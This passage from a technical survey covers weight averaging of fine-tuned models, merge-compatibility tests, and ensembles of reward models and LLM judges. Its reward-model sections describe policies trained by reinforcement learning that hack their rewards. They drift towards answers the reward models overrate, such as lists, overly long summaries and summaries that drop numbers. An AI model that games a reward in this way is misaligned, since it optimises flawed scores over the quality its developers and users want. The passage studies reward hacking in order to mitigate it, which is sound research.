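| PAWS-QQP (reordered words), F1 score | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 42.4 ± 0.4 |
| CoLA, correlation | 60.1 ± 1.7 | 60.0 |
| CoLA sentences from new sources, correlation | 53.7 ± 1.5 | 57.6 |

On MNLI, the smaller cluster held 12 of the 100 models. Five models drawn at random for a soup would include members of both clusters about 48% of the time. On CoLA, the second cluster was a single model, which did better than all the others on sentences from new sources.

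Juneja and colleagues describe the smaller MNLI cluster as models that treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words, and the larger one as models that use syntax. Both descriptions are too simple. The larger cluster still gets 70% of the word-overlap examples wrong, and its members tend to follow the clause shortcut more often than those of the smaller cluster. A model that only matched words would also accept "the dog barked", since all its words occur in the first sentence. Models that avoid this mistake must be using something besides word overlap.

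### Strategy or quality

The smaller MNLI and QQP clusters are also slightly worse on ordinary data, so the clusters might simply separate better models from worse ones. The means of the two MNLI clusters differ by 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster on MNLI and 1.9 on HANS. The means of the QQP clusters differ by 7.0 standard deviations on QQP but only 2.4 on the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP. Juneja and colleagues concede that PAWS-QQP may not capture how the QQP clusters really differ.

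The evidence that models use different strategies is stronger on MNLI. A model that is simply worse overall should do worse on every part of HANS, but models that avoided the clause shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI itself. The CoLA outlier also suggests a different strategy, though it is only one model. Its score on familiar sentences was ordinary, at 0.06 standard deviations from the mean (the paper's text misprints this as 0.6), and it was unusual only on new sentences.

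A model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of its minimum did, so sharpness does not explain the clusters well. The plain distance between two models' weights gave clusters almost as clear as those from the convexity gap, and this measure needs no test data.

Longer training did not bring the clusters together. On QQP, models near the boundary drifted towards the larger cluster, while those at the centre of either cluster moved further in. How the output layer is initialised seems to matter more. When the researchers trained that layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, as in the best DomainBed runs, the convexity gaps shrank and the clusters largely disappeared. They warn that the resulting models are more alike, which reduces the potential gain from ensembling. Different initial output layers cannot be the only cause of the clusters, because the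 CoLA models all started with the same one.

Better pretraining may help too. RoBERTa has BERT's architecture but was pretrained for longer. Its fine-tuned versions did much better on HANS and formed no clear clusters, although barriers of similar size still separated some of them.

Juneja and colleagues suggest that barriers between strategies could explain why model soups help less on text than on images. Such barriers probably do not explain why the uniform soup of BERT models scored 0 on CoLA, since 47 of these 48 CoLA models had no substantial gap between them. The high learning rates in that sweep are a simpler explanation.

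### What it means to share a mechanism

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same link in image classifiers, where they could control the features. They assume that independent factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention changes only one factor. A model is invariant to an intervention if its loss does not rise, on average, when that factor takes other values. Two models have the same mechanism if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

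If we replace the sky behind an airplane with water, the loss of a classifier that uses only wings stays the same, while the loss of one that uses the background changes, so the two have different mechanisms. The definition is coarse because it ignores how much a classifier depends on each factor. A classifier that depends heavily on the background and one that depends on it slightly count as having the same mechanism if they agree on every other factor.

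The main conjecture is that two trained models must have different mechanisms if they cannot be linearly connected, even after reordering their neurons. But models with different mechanisms can sometimes be connected. For example, a model could score photographs by $w_1 a + w_2 b$, where $a$ is 1 if the photograph shows wings and $b$ is 1 if it shows sky. If $a$ and $b$ always agree in the training photographs, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give perfect scores on them by different mechanisms. Every mixture of the two also gives perfect scores, because $(1-\lambda)a + \lambda b = a$.

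Lubana and colleagues consider such exceptions mainly theoretical, because gradient descent should learn all equally simple features together. WiSE-FT suggests that the exceptions may matter in practice, because the pretrained and fine-tuned CLIP models differed widely in accuracy on paintings and sculptures, yet averaging them still worked well. This gap makes it plausible that the models also differed in mechanism under this definition, but does not prove it.

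### Why different features can create a barrier

The theory covers networks with one hidden layer. Each hidden unit outputs 0 for negative inputs, as in the wing-and-hull example, and the network outputs the mean of its units' outputs. If two such networks, and every point on the line between them, fit the training data perfectly, then each unit must be active on the same training examples in both networks.

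Suppose that for some photograph a unit's input is 2 in one network and −2 in the other. Its outputs are 2 and 0, with a mean of 1. In the averaged network its input is 0, so its output is 0. Averaging the weights can lower a unit's output below this mean but never raise it above, so other units can't offset the loss and the averaged network's score is too low.

A feature's complexity is measured by how many thresholds it takes to separate the classes. A simple feature needs one, while a complex feature whose classes alternate in five bands, for example, needs four. Gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest feature that predicts the label. Units that pick out narrow bands are active on different examples from units that apply one threshold. The paper concludes that no reordering of units can connect a network that uses the simple feature to one that uses the complex feature.

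This theorem proves only a restricted version of the conjecture's converse, that networks whose mechanisms differ in complexity cannot be connected. The conjecture itself, that networks with the same mechanism can always be connected after reordering their neurons, is supported mostly by experiments. In small networks with 512 hidden units, reordering connected two networks that both used the complex feature, but it did not connect a network that used the simple feature to one that used the complex feature.

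### Photographs with a telltale box

For larger networks, the researchers added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position depended on the class. They could then remove the box, move it at random, or keep it and swap the photograph behind it. A ResNet-18 trained with the boxes relied on them, while one trained without them ignored the boxes. The researchers could connect the two networks with a curved path of low loss but not a straight one, even after reordering the neurons.

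They also trained networks on images with boxes and then fine-tuned them on clean images. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped using the box. When the box predicted every label in the first stage, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate, because the original network had learned nothing useful about the photographs.

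The table shows a related experiment with only 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. In the first stage, 60% of the images had a box. In the last column, the correct answer is the class that the box indicates, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Random box | Random photograph, informative box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small learning rate | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
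| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean images therefore hardly reduced the networks' reliance on the box. If we fine-tuned several copies this way, they would probably average well but share the same spurious feature. Connectivity-based fine-tuning, the paper's own method, creates a barrier by raising the loss at points between the new weights and the old ones. A second penalty keeps the average features of each class similar with and without the box. On a CIFAR-100 version of the test, removing the barrier penalty raised the score in the last column from 14.6% to 81.6%. The resulting model differs usefully from the original, but the two can no longer be averaged.

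### Tests to run before averaging

The most direct way to test whether two checkpoints can be averaged is to evaluate models along the line between them. The midpoint is the averaged model, so the scan measures its performance directly, at least on the data used. Comparing every pair among 100 models took Juneja and colleagues 114 GPU-hours. A scan on training data may be enough to find clusters, since convexity gaps in the training loss also predicted accuracy on HANS.

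A scan that finds no loss barrier between two models doesn't show how much averaging them will help, since near copies have no barrier either. It also covers only two models. Juneja and colleagues found slight rises in the loss in the middle of triangles formed by three models from the same cluster, so it is worth testing a larger soup directly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the models' internal features. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models on the same inputs, one row per input, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version is

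$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 if one model's features are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. Reordering neurons is a kind of rotation, so two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units have a CKA of 1, although their weight average can be useless. CKA therefore cannot detect misordered neurons.

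The evidence that CKA predicts how well models merge is mixed. *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (2024) compares ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which restricts each weight change to a small number of directions. LoRA models trained on different tasks had much lower CKA and merged less well. Aligning their updates before merging improved results by up to 4.3%. This supports the paper's hypothesis that misalignment was part of the problem, but it does not test CKA as a predictor. Pari (2025), in *Improving and Analyzing Model Merging Methods for Adaptation*, also reports that as models specialise, their CKA falls and merging becomes less effective.

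A more local measure did better in a direct comparison. *To Align or Not To Align* (Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić, 2026) lists each input's ten nearest neighbours according to each of two models and counts how many appear in both lists. If six do, the overlap for that input is 0.6. The paper's compatibility score, COMPASS, multiplies the mean overlap by a measure of how much the pretrained model's neighbourhoods differ from those of other pretrained models.

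COMPASS was tested on 14 pretrained image models, each fine-tuned separately on eight tasks. The weights of every pair of checkpoints from the same pretrained model were averaged, giving 392 merges. COMPASS had a correlation of 0.70 with the share of original accuracy that each task kept after merging, compared with 0.67 for neighbourhood overlap alone and 0.25 for CKA. The best merge was among the five that COMPASS ranked highest.

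These figures are less encouraging for choosing among checkpoints of a single pretrained model. Most of the variation was between pretrained models, and the median rank correlation within a single model was only 0.28. The correlation for overlap alone also depended on the test inputs, falling from 0.67 with handwritten digits to 0.42 with images from all eight tasks. Gröger and colleagues measured retained accuracy on different tasks, not robustness on one task. High overlap favours compatible models, but identical checkpoints have an overlap of 1 and gain nothing from averaging.

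Crosscoders can give a more detailed picture of how features differ. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for several models. If $h_m$ is the activation of model $m$ on a piece of text, the crosscoder computes

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_m W_m h_m + b\Big), \qquad \hat h_m = D_m z,$$

where $\sigma$ keeps only the strongest features and $\hat h_m$ approximates the original activation. Each feature has one strength in $z$ but a separate direction in each model, given by a column of $D_m$. If that column is about equally long for two models, they share the feature. If it is near zero for one, the feature belongs to the other.

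Two models can share a feature but use it at different rates. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) compared a language model before and after it learned from a stronger model's scores. Training created no new features and only changed how the model used existing ones. Because an ordinary crosscoder computes a single $z$ for all the models, it could not measure this change, and the researchers developed a way to read each checkpoint separately. Similarly, the two BERT clusters may have inherited the same features for words and syntax but given them different weight.

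Crosscoders can also miss small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delta-Crosscoder* that features from narrow fine-tuning are rare and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary fills up with shared features. Their version adds a training term for the difference between the models' activations. Both studies used crosscoders to explain what training had changed, and neither shows that a crosscoder can predict the result of averaging.

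### Reordering neurons or averaging predictions

Git Re-Basin, by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, offers ways to find the reordering of units that can make separately trained networks suitable for averaging. For their tests, Lubana and colleagues used one that runs the same inputs through both networks and, layer by layer, pairs the units whose activations match best.

Reordering neurons does not change what each one computes, so if one network detects matching words and another tracks who did what to whom, there may be no matching neurons to pair. When Juneja and colleagues tried the method on their BERT models, it found no better match than the existing order. The barriers therefore probably do not come from misordered neurons, although the method may have missed a better order.

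Curved paths don't solve the problem either. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) joined independently trained image generators by moving a few layers at a time and retraining after each move. Each point on such a path is a newly trained network rather than an average of the two ends. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the MNLI clusters along which the ordinary loss stayed almost constant, but the loss on HANS rose.

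Prediction averaging can still combine models from different clusters, even though averaging their weights works poorly. One could also average the weights within each cluster, then average the predictions of the two resulting models, which requires running only two networks. Juneja and colleagues tested neither option, but their figures limit the possible gain. If both models wrongly give "follows" the highest score, their average does too. A typical model from the larger MNLI cluster is right on 30.1% of the word-overlap examples, and one from the smaller cluster on 9.6%. Even if they were never right on the same example, both would be wrong on about 60% of them, so averaging their predictions could reach at most about 40% accuracy.

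## Reward models and the errors they share

In the tests so far, mistakes shared by all the averaged models mattered only as often as the test data triggered them. Shared mistakes are a bigger problem for reward models, because a language model trained against them drifts towards the answers they score too highly.

### From preferences to reward hacking

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward, which is meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers usually build one from a language model by replacing its output layer. They then fine-tune it on pairs of answers, where a person or another model has marked the better one. If the two answers have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that the second is better is

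$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_2-r_1)}}.$$

A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%.

Developers commonly use the reward in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the language model, called the policy, so that high-reward answers become more likely. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from their starting values.

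Both methods select for answers that the reward model overrates as well as for good answers. With enough optimization, the reward keeps rising while quality falls, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimization. The policy's answers also become less like those in the preference data during training, so the distribution shift grows.

Averaging evaluators' scores reduces how much the top-scoring answer is overrated. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that if the averaged error has variance $v$ and roughly normal tails, the highest score among $K$ answers overstates that answer's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. In one of the paper's audits, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, so averaging them divided the error variance by about 1.5. With that reduction, the bound for four judges and 512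 answers is the same as for one judge and 64 answers, because $64^{1.5} = 512$.

### WARM: ten runs from one pretrained model

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, introduced weight averaging for reward models. Their reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, and a large language model, PaLM-L, supplied the preference labels in place of people. They fine-tuned a smaller model, PaLM-XXS, ten times. The runs differed in several ways:

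- the order of the training examples
- the learning rate, which was 1, 4 or 10 × 10⁻⁵
- the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random), which was 5% or 10%
- the starting checkpoint, taken after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of earlier training on good summaries

As in the best DomainBed runs, all ten reward models began with the same output layer, trained in advance, to help keep them linearly connected. Starting from different checkpoints resembles Ratatouille's use of auxiliary tasks but takes less compute, because the checkpoints all come from a single run.

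The researchers ranked the ten models by accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries written by other language models, then averaged the best two, the best six or all ten. Ranking models this way requires labelled examples of the shifted data. In tests on pairs of models, the weight average beat the mean accuracy of the two models by less than one percentage point and was about as accurate as the prediction average.

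The differences were much larger after reinforcement learning. PaLM-L preferred summaries from a policy trained against the six-model average to those from a policy trained against the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Scores from a separate, larger reward model rose and then collapsed during training, the usual sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse. Ten models delayed it more than six but did not raise the peak score, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

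The 79.4% figure calls for some caution. PaLM-L also supplied the training labels, so the test counts any quirk in its preferences as quality. Ramé and colleagues also found that single reward models work best with a stronger KL penalty than weight averages do, so using the same penalty for both may have put the single model at a disadvantage. To save computation, they tried prediction averaging with only two models, and it gave worse policies than a weight average of two.

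### Forgetting swapped labels

Preference labels are often wrong or inconsistent. To imitate this, Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, fine-tuned pairs of reward models on the altered data, and compared the two kinds of average on four sets of examples.

| Examples | Weight average compared with prediction average |
|---|---|
| Training pairs with swapped labels | reproduces far fewer of the wrong labels |
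| Training pairs with correct labels | slightly less accurate |
| New pairs of the same kind | equal or slightly better |
| New pairs from other language models | better, by at most about two points |

The paper explains this with Lin and colleagues' feature model, in which a classifier has a mask that selects features and a readout that uses them. Suppose each run learns a certain feature with probability $p$, and the feature's mask and readout weights are both 1 if the run learned it and 0 if not. Averaging the predictions of many models gives the feature a coefficient of $p$. Averaging their weights gives a mean mask weight of $p$ and a mean readout weight of $p$, so the coefficient is their product, $p^2$.

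A feature that each model learns with probability $p = 0.9$ keeps a coefficient of 0.81 in the weight average, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps only 0.01. The common feature counts 9 times as much as the rare one in averaged predictions and 81 times as much in averaged weights. These figures are limits as the number of models grows. For $M$ models that learn the feature independently, the expected coefficient in the weight average is $p^2 + p(1-p)/M$.

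| Average | Coefficient at p = 0.9 | Coefficient at p = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, any number of models | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Weights, 2 models | 0.855 | 0.055 | 16 |
| Weights, 6 models | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| Weights, very many models | 0.81 | 0.01 | 81 |

For two models, this is the 4-to-2 weighting of shared features from the colour-patch theory.

A swapped label contradicts the general features, so a model can fit it only by memorising incidental details of that example, and different runs memorise different details. Suppose the general features add 0.8 to the better summary's score, and each of six models has memorised a different detail that adds 1 to the worse summary's score. Each model then scores the worse summary 0.2 higher, and so does the average of their predictions. In the weight average, each detail has a coefficient of 1/36, so the six together add only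 1/6 to the worse summary's score, and the better summary scores 0.63 higher.

The same arithmetic also weakens a useful feature that only one member has. Suppose one of six reward models has learned to check whether the figures in a summary match the post, and deducts 1 point if they do not. A wrong figure lowers the summary's score by 1/6 of a point in the prediction average but only 1/36 in the weight average. Ramé and colleagues describe the features that most runs learn as invariant across runs, but such features need not be invariant when the data change. If every run learns to prefer long summaries, $p$ is 1 and both averages keep the preference at full strength. The paper lists this as a limitation.

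For a network with $L$ layers, the paper suggests replacing $p^2$ with $p^L$. With ten layers, a feature that nine in ten runs learn would then keep only 35% of its strength, which is hard to reconcile with how closely the two kinds of average agreed in accuracy on ordinary data. Like the 4-to-2 weighting, the effect is probably much weaker in real fine-tuned networks, though the swapped-label test suggests that its direction is right.

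### Averaged predictions and cautious rules

Running every reward model separately takes more compute, but it shows where their scores differ. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The table applies each method to three invented answers, subtracting half the variance in the third method.

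| Five scores | True quality | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.8 from every model | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 from every model | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second because of one faulty model. The two cautious rules avoid this mistake. None of the three rules can detect the fault in the last row, because all five models share it.

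The five reward models in the experiments were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data, and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. A larger "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judgement, both in labelling the training pairs and in scoring the final answers. In half the tests, the researchers flipped a random 25% of the labels.

The experiments used best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Combining the reward models improved the final gold score over the average single model by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The plain mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, while the two cautious rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which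 noticeably lowered performance. Adding a fifth model to the ensemble made little difference in most cases.

These results are encouraging partly because of how the experiment was designed. The gold model both defines the truth and produces the labels, and the added noise is random, so a systematic fault in human labels, such as a preference for long answers, cannot show up as an error. The five models can still share faults from their common pretraining, but the experiment leaves out systematic labeling faults, which are an important source of shared mistakes.

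### Pretraining seeds against fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference labels for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They also varied the pretraining, which few researchers can afford to repeat. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from a common collection. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

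The researchers formed two kinds of five-member ensemble from these reward models. Members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretrained model and differ in their fine-tuning seed, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different pretrained model. The researchers used the ensemble's mean reward to choose among 64 summaries or 32 assistant answers. The table shows how often the chosen response beat one from the original policy, according to a larger reward model.

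| Task and reward model size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant answers, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant answers, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant answers, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

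Varying the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from averaging on summaries and raised it by roughly 40% to 90% on assistant answers. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it might share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test for the 3-billion-parameter models with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The pretraining ensemble was clearly better on summaries, but the two did not differ significantly on assistant answers.

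The scores also show that part of a reward model's apparent success is specific to that model. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 higher on average than a random summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored those choices 1.96 higher, or 89% as much. For models with a different pretraining seed, the gain was only 1.68, or 76%. Reward models that share their pretraining therefore share some of their errors. An ordinary test would not reveal these differences, because the 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

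This seriously limits weight averaging. Networks pretrained from different random weights are normally separated by a loss barrier, so a method like WARM can use only the weaker source of diversity, differences in fine-tuning. Getting the benefit of different pretraining requires averaging predictions instead, which means running every model in the ensemble.

### Faults that no ensemble removed

Even the pretraining ensembles did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against the mean reward of five models with different pretraining seeds, and against each model alone. They then looked for ways the policies' answers had drifted from the preference data.

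- **Assistant answers:** About 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training, the share rose to roughly 50% for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- **Summaries of Reddit posts:** The ensemble's policy wrote summaries twice as long as before. The longest passage copied directly from the post also doubled in length.
- **Summaries of news articles, trained for factual accuracy:** The summaries became shorter and left out numbers, with the ensemble and with every member. A summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to be wrong.

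On the news task, ensembles were only slightly better than single models and the pretraining seed made little difference, probably because every reward model favoured the same simple strategy. Shared errors like this are part of the bias term $b^2$ in the squared-error formula.

Small preferences in the data explain some of the faults. People had preferred slightly longer summaries, and reinforcement learning amplified this preference far beyond anything in the training pairs. The lists are harder to explain, because they were no more common among preferred answers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully near the training data but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from it. When that happens, penalising disagreement does not prevent the error.

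No analysis of the scores alone can separate an answer's quality from an error that all the models share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves this with a simple substitution. If each score is quality plus error, adding any amount $h$ to an answer's quality and subtracting $h$ from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, five scores of 6 are equally compatible with a quality of 6 and no error, or a quality of 1 and a shared error of 5. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble, such as a known correct answer.

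Some shared faults come from pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and used the same preference data. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". The researchers found the same difference in the underlying pretrained models and in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings. The difference persisted as they varied the amount of preference data.

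*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the preference data. Fine-tuning one base model ten times would probably leave biases like this in all ten copies. Averaging predictions from reward models built on different base models could cancel biases that point in different directions, but not those that come from shared preference data.

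### Reward models and judges in 2025 and 2026

Shared errors still seem to be the main limit in newer results. One response is to collect new labels as the policy changes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and reinforcement learning four times. They compared using only the latest reward model with using the mean reward, the lowest reward or the weight average of the models from all rounds so far. Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, but a small amount remained after four rounds with every design. Training on the pooled preference data from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of handling that data. As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, a larger model supplied the labels and the ground truth, so these tests also don't cover systematic human errors.

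The compute needed to combine models is a smaller obstacle. *Merge and Guide* (2025) used value models, which predict the reward of an unfinished answer, to steer a language model as it writes. When trading off harmlessness against another goal, averaging the value models' weights into a single model gave almost the same results as running all of them. But a single model that reproduces the average of several models' predictions also reproduces the errors those models share.

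Many developers now ask general language models to judge answers directly, so it is easy to combine models from different companies. These panels are more varied than a set of fine-tuned reward models, but their members still make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured a mean error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which together provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the equivalent number above 4.8. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one system appeared significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

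*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a worse case, in which nine judges were worth only two independent ones. That implies a mean correlation of about 0.44. The best single judge beat the panel's majority vote because the vote diluted its answers with weaker, largely redundant ones. Established methods for weighting the judges did not close the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. An earlier study, which the paper cites, found that panels of small, varied models did better than one large judge on six datasets, so panels can help when their members are different enough.

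Changing the type of judge may not be enough to avoid shared errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models from two vendors and found that errors were correlated across the two types. Possible reasons include similar training, unstated conventions in the scoring rules and disagreement among the human raters, but the data could not separate them. If the human labels are inconsistent, some of the apparent shared error may come from the labels rather than the judges.

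Combining judges can help but still miss much of the possible gain. In another audit in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, five judges each scored 32 attempts by a weak language model at 120 school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 44 problems. Choosing the attempt with the highest mean score found a correct one for 12 of these, while the best single judge found one for 9. The best of the more elaborate rules found one for 13, not a significant improvement on the mean.

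Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples to measure their accuracy and find the mistakes they share. They also advise using these examples to choose a voting method before applying it to new data, because the best method depends on whether most judges share an error or only a small group does.

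## Language models in mid-training

The reward-model ensembles started from finished language models. Developers can also create and average different checkpoints while the language model is still in training.

Mid-training comes between pretraining and the final tuning that turns a language model into an assistant. It continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute AI2, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and mid-trained on 50 billion. During mid-training, the learning rate fell steadily to zero. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a mid-training mix of 100 billion tokens for a later model, with about 19% from five collections of mathematics and another 10% from one collection of code.

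### When a longer run stops helping

*Trajectory Soup* (Huang, Tian et al., 2026) studies mid-training on Ling-3.0-Tiny, a model with 7.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them used per token, that had already been pretrained on 30 trillion tokens. During mid-training, its mean accuracy on 41 benchmarks rose quickly, levelled off and then declined. The curve fitted to the checkpoints rises from 65.9% at 25 billion tokens of mid-training to 66.9% at 425 billion. If accuracy had kept following that curve instead of declining, it would have gained only another 0.05 points by 600 billion.

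Improvement may slow in mid-training for two reasons. First, a model of fixed size learns less and less from a limited collection of text. Second, each training step uses only a small sample of the data, so the weights keep jittering around a good region instead of settling in it. Averaging checkpoints can remove this jitter, but it cannot make the text more informative.

The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed to the plateau. Huang and colleagues held the rate constant in this run after a short warm-up, which keeps the jitter large. Teams such as AI2 lower the rate partly to reduce this jitter.

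### Averaging along one run

Many developers now average the late checkpoints of a single run. The base model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six checkpoints, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the recent ones. Developers also need to judge a model partway through pretraining, and they usually do this by starting a side run that lowers the learning rate. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging recent checkpoints instead, which gives a similar estimate without the extra training. Over a run of 25 trillion tokens, the best of three averages beat the latest checkpoint by 2 to 4 points on 12 benchmarks. Taking the best of three slightly overstates the gain, but the developers also chose an average as their final base model.

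The checkpoints have to come from nearby points in training. *Checkpoint Merging via Bayesian Optimization in LLM Pretraining* (2024) tested all 55 pairs of 11 checkpoints from one model, Baichuan2. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions, the checkpoint at 2.2 trillion tokens scored 54.98%, and averaging it with the checkpoint at 1.98 trillion raised the score to 56.65%. Averages of distant checkpoints could score far worse than either checkpoint alone. For training on long documents, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) recommends averaging only the last four checkpoints, to leave out stale weights.

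The gain from averaging can also be too small to matter. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) tested 22 averages of late checkpoints. The best ones brought small improvements, mainly in German, and the developers kept a single checkpoint as their base model. They had already lowered the learning rate by then, which probably left little jitter for averaging to remove.

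### Branches from one checkpoint

Checkpoints from one run share the effects of its data order and settings, so averaging them cannot cancel those effects. Huang and colleagues instead started five runs, or branches, from the same pretrained checkpoint and trained them all on the same text.

| Branch | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | none (learning rate 3.39 × 10⁻⁴, batch size 256) |
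| 2 | different order of the data |
| 3 | learning rate 2.40 × 10⁻⁴, batch size 128 |
| 4 | learning rate falls to a tenth of its peak |
| 5 | optimizer momentum 0.9 instead of 0 |

The researchers accepted a branch only if its training loss was at most 1% above the baseline's after the same number of tokens. All five branches passed. This limit keeps out badly trained branches, but it does not test whether the weights average well. To test that, they measured the loss along the line between two branches' weights and found a point with a lower loss than either branch.

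They also compared the directions in which the branches had moved. They smoothed each branch by averaging its checkpoints, then found the direction along which the smoothed weights varied most. The cosine similarity between these directions was positive but low for every pair, so the branches shared some progress but moved mostly in different directions.

Their method, Trajectory Soup, has three steps:

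1. Train each branch for up to 600 billion tokens and save a checkpoint every 25 billion.
2. Rank each branch's checkpoints on validation data and average the best $K$.
3. Average the resulting models across the $N$ branches.

Every branch contributes the same number of checkpoints, so the result is the plain average of all $NK$. Choosing checkpoints branch by branch only ensures that each branch is weighted equally.

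### Bias, variation within a run and variation between runs

Huang and colleagues explain the method with a simple model of the loss. They assume that all the checkpoints lie in one bowl-shaped region with its lowest point at $\theta^*$, where the loss is $\mathcal{L}^*$. If $H$ describes the curvature of the bowl and $\vartheta$ is the model that a random training procedure produces, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\vartheta)] - \mathcal{L}^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\lVert \mathbb{E}[\vartheta]-\theta^*\big\rVert_H^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\mathrm{Cov}(\vartheta)\big),$$

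where $\lVert x\rVert_H^2 = x^{\top}Hx$. The first term is the bias, which measures how far the mean outcome lies from the bottom of the bowl. The second is the variance around that mean. They split the variance into $V_{\text{intra}}$, the jitter of checkpoints within a run, and $V_{\text{inter}}$, which comes from an offset that one run carries through all its checkpoints.

If a model has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss is $\theta^2/2$, the best weight is 0. Suppose the checkpoints of one run scatter around 0.8 and those of another around −0.6. Averaging many checkpoints from the first run gives a weight near 0.8 and a loss of about 0.32. Doing the same for the second run gives a loss of about 0.18. Averaging the two resulting weights gives a weight near 0.1 and a loss of about 0.005.

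For $N$ independent runs with the same variances and $K$ checkpoints from each, the expected excess loss is

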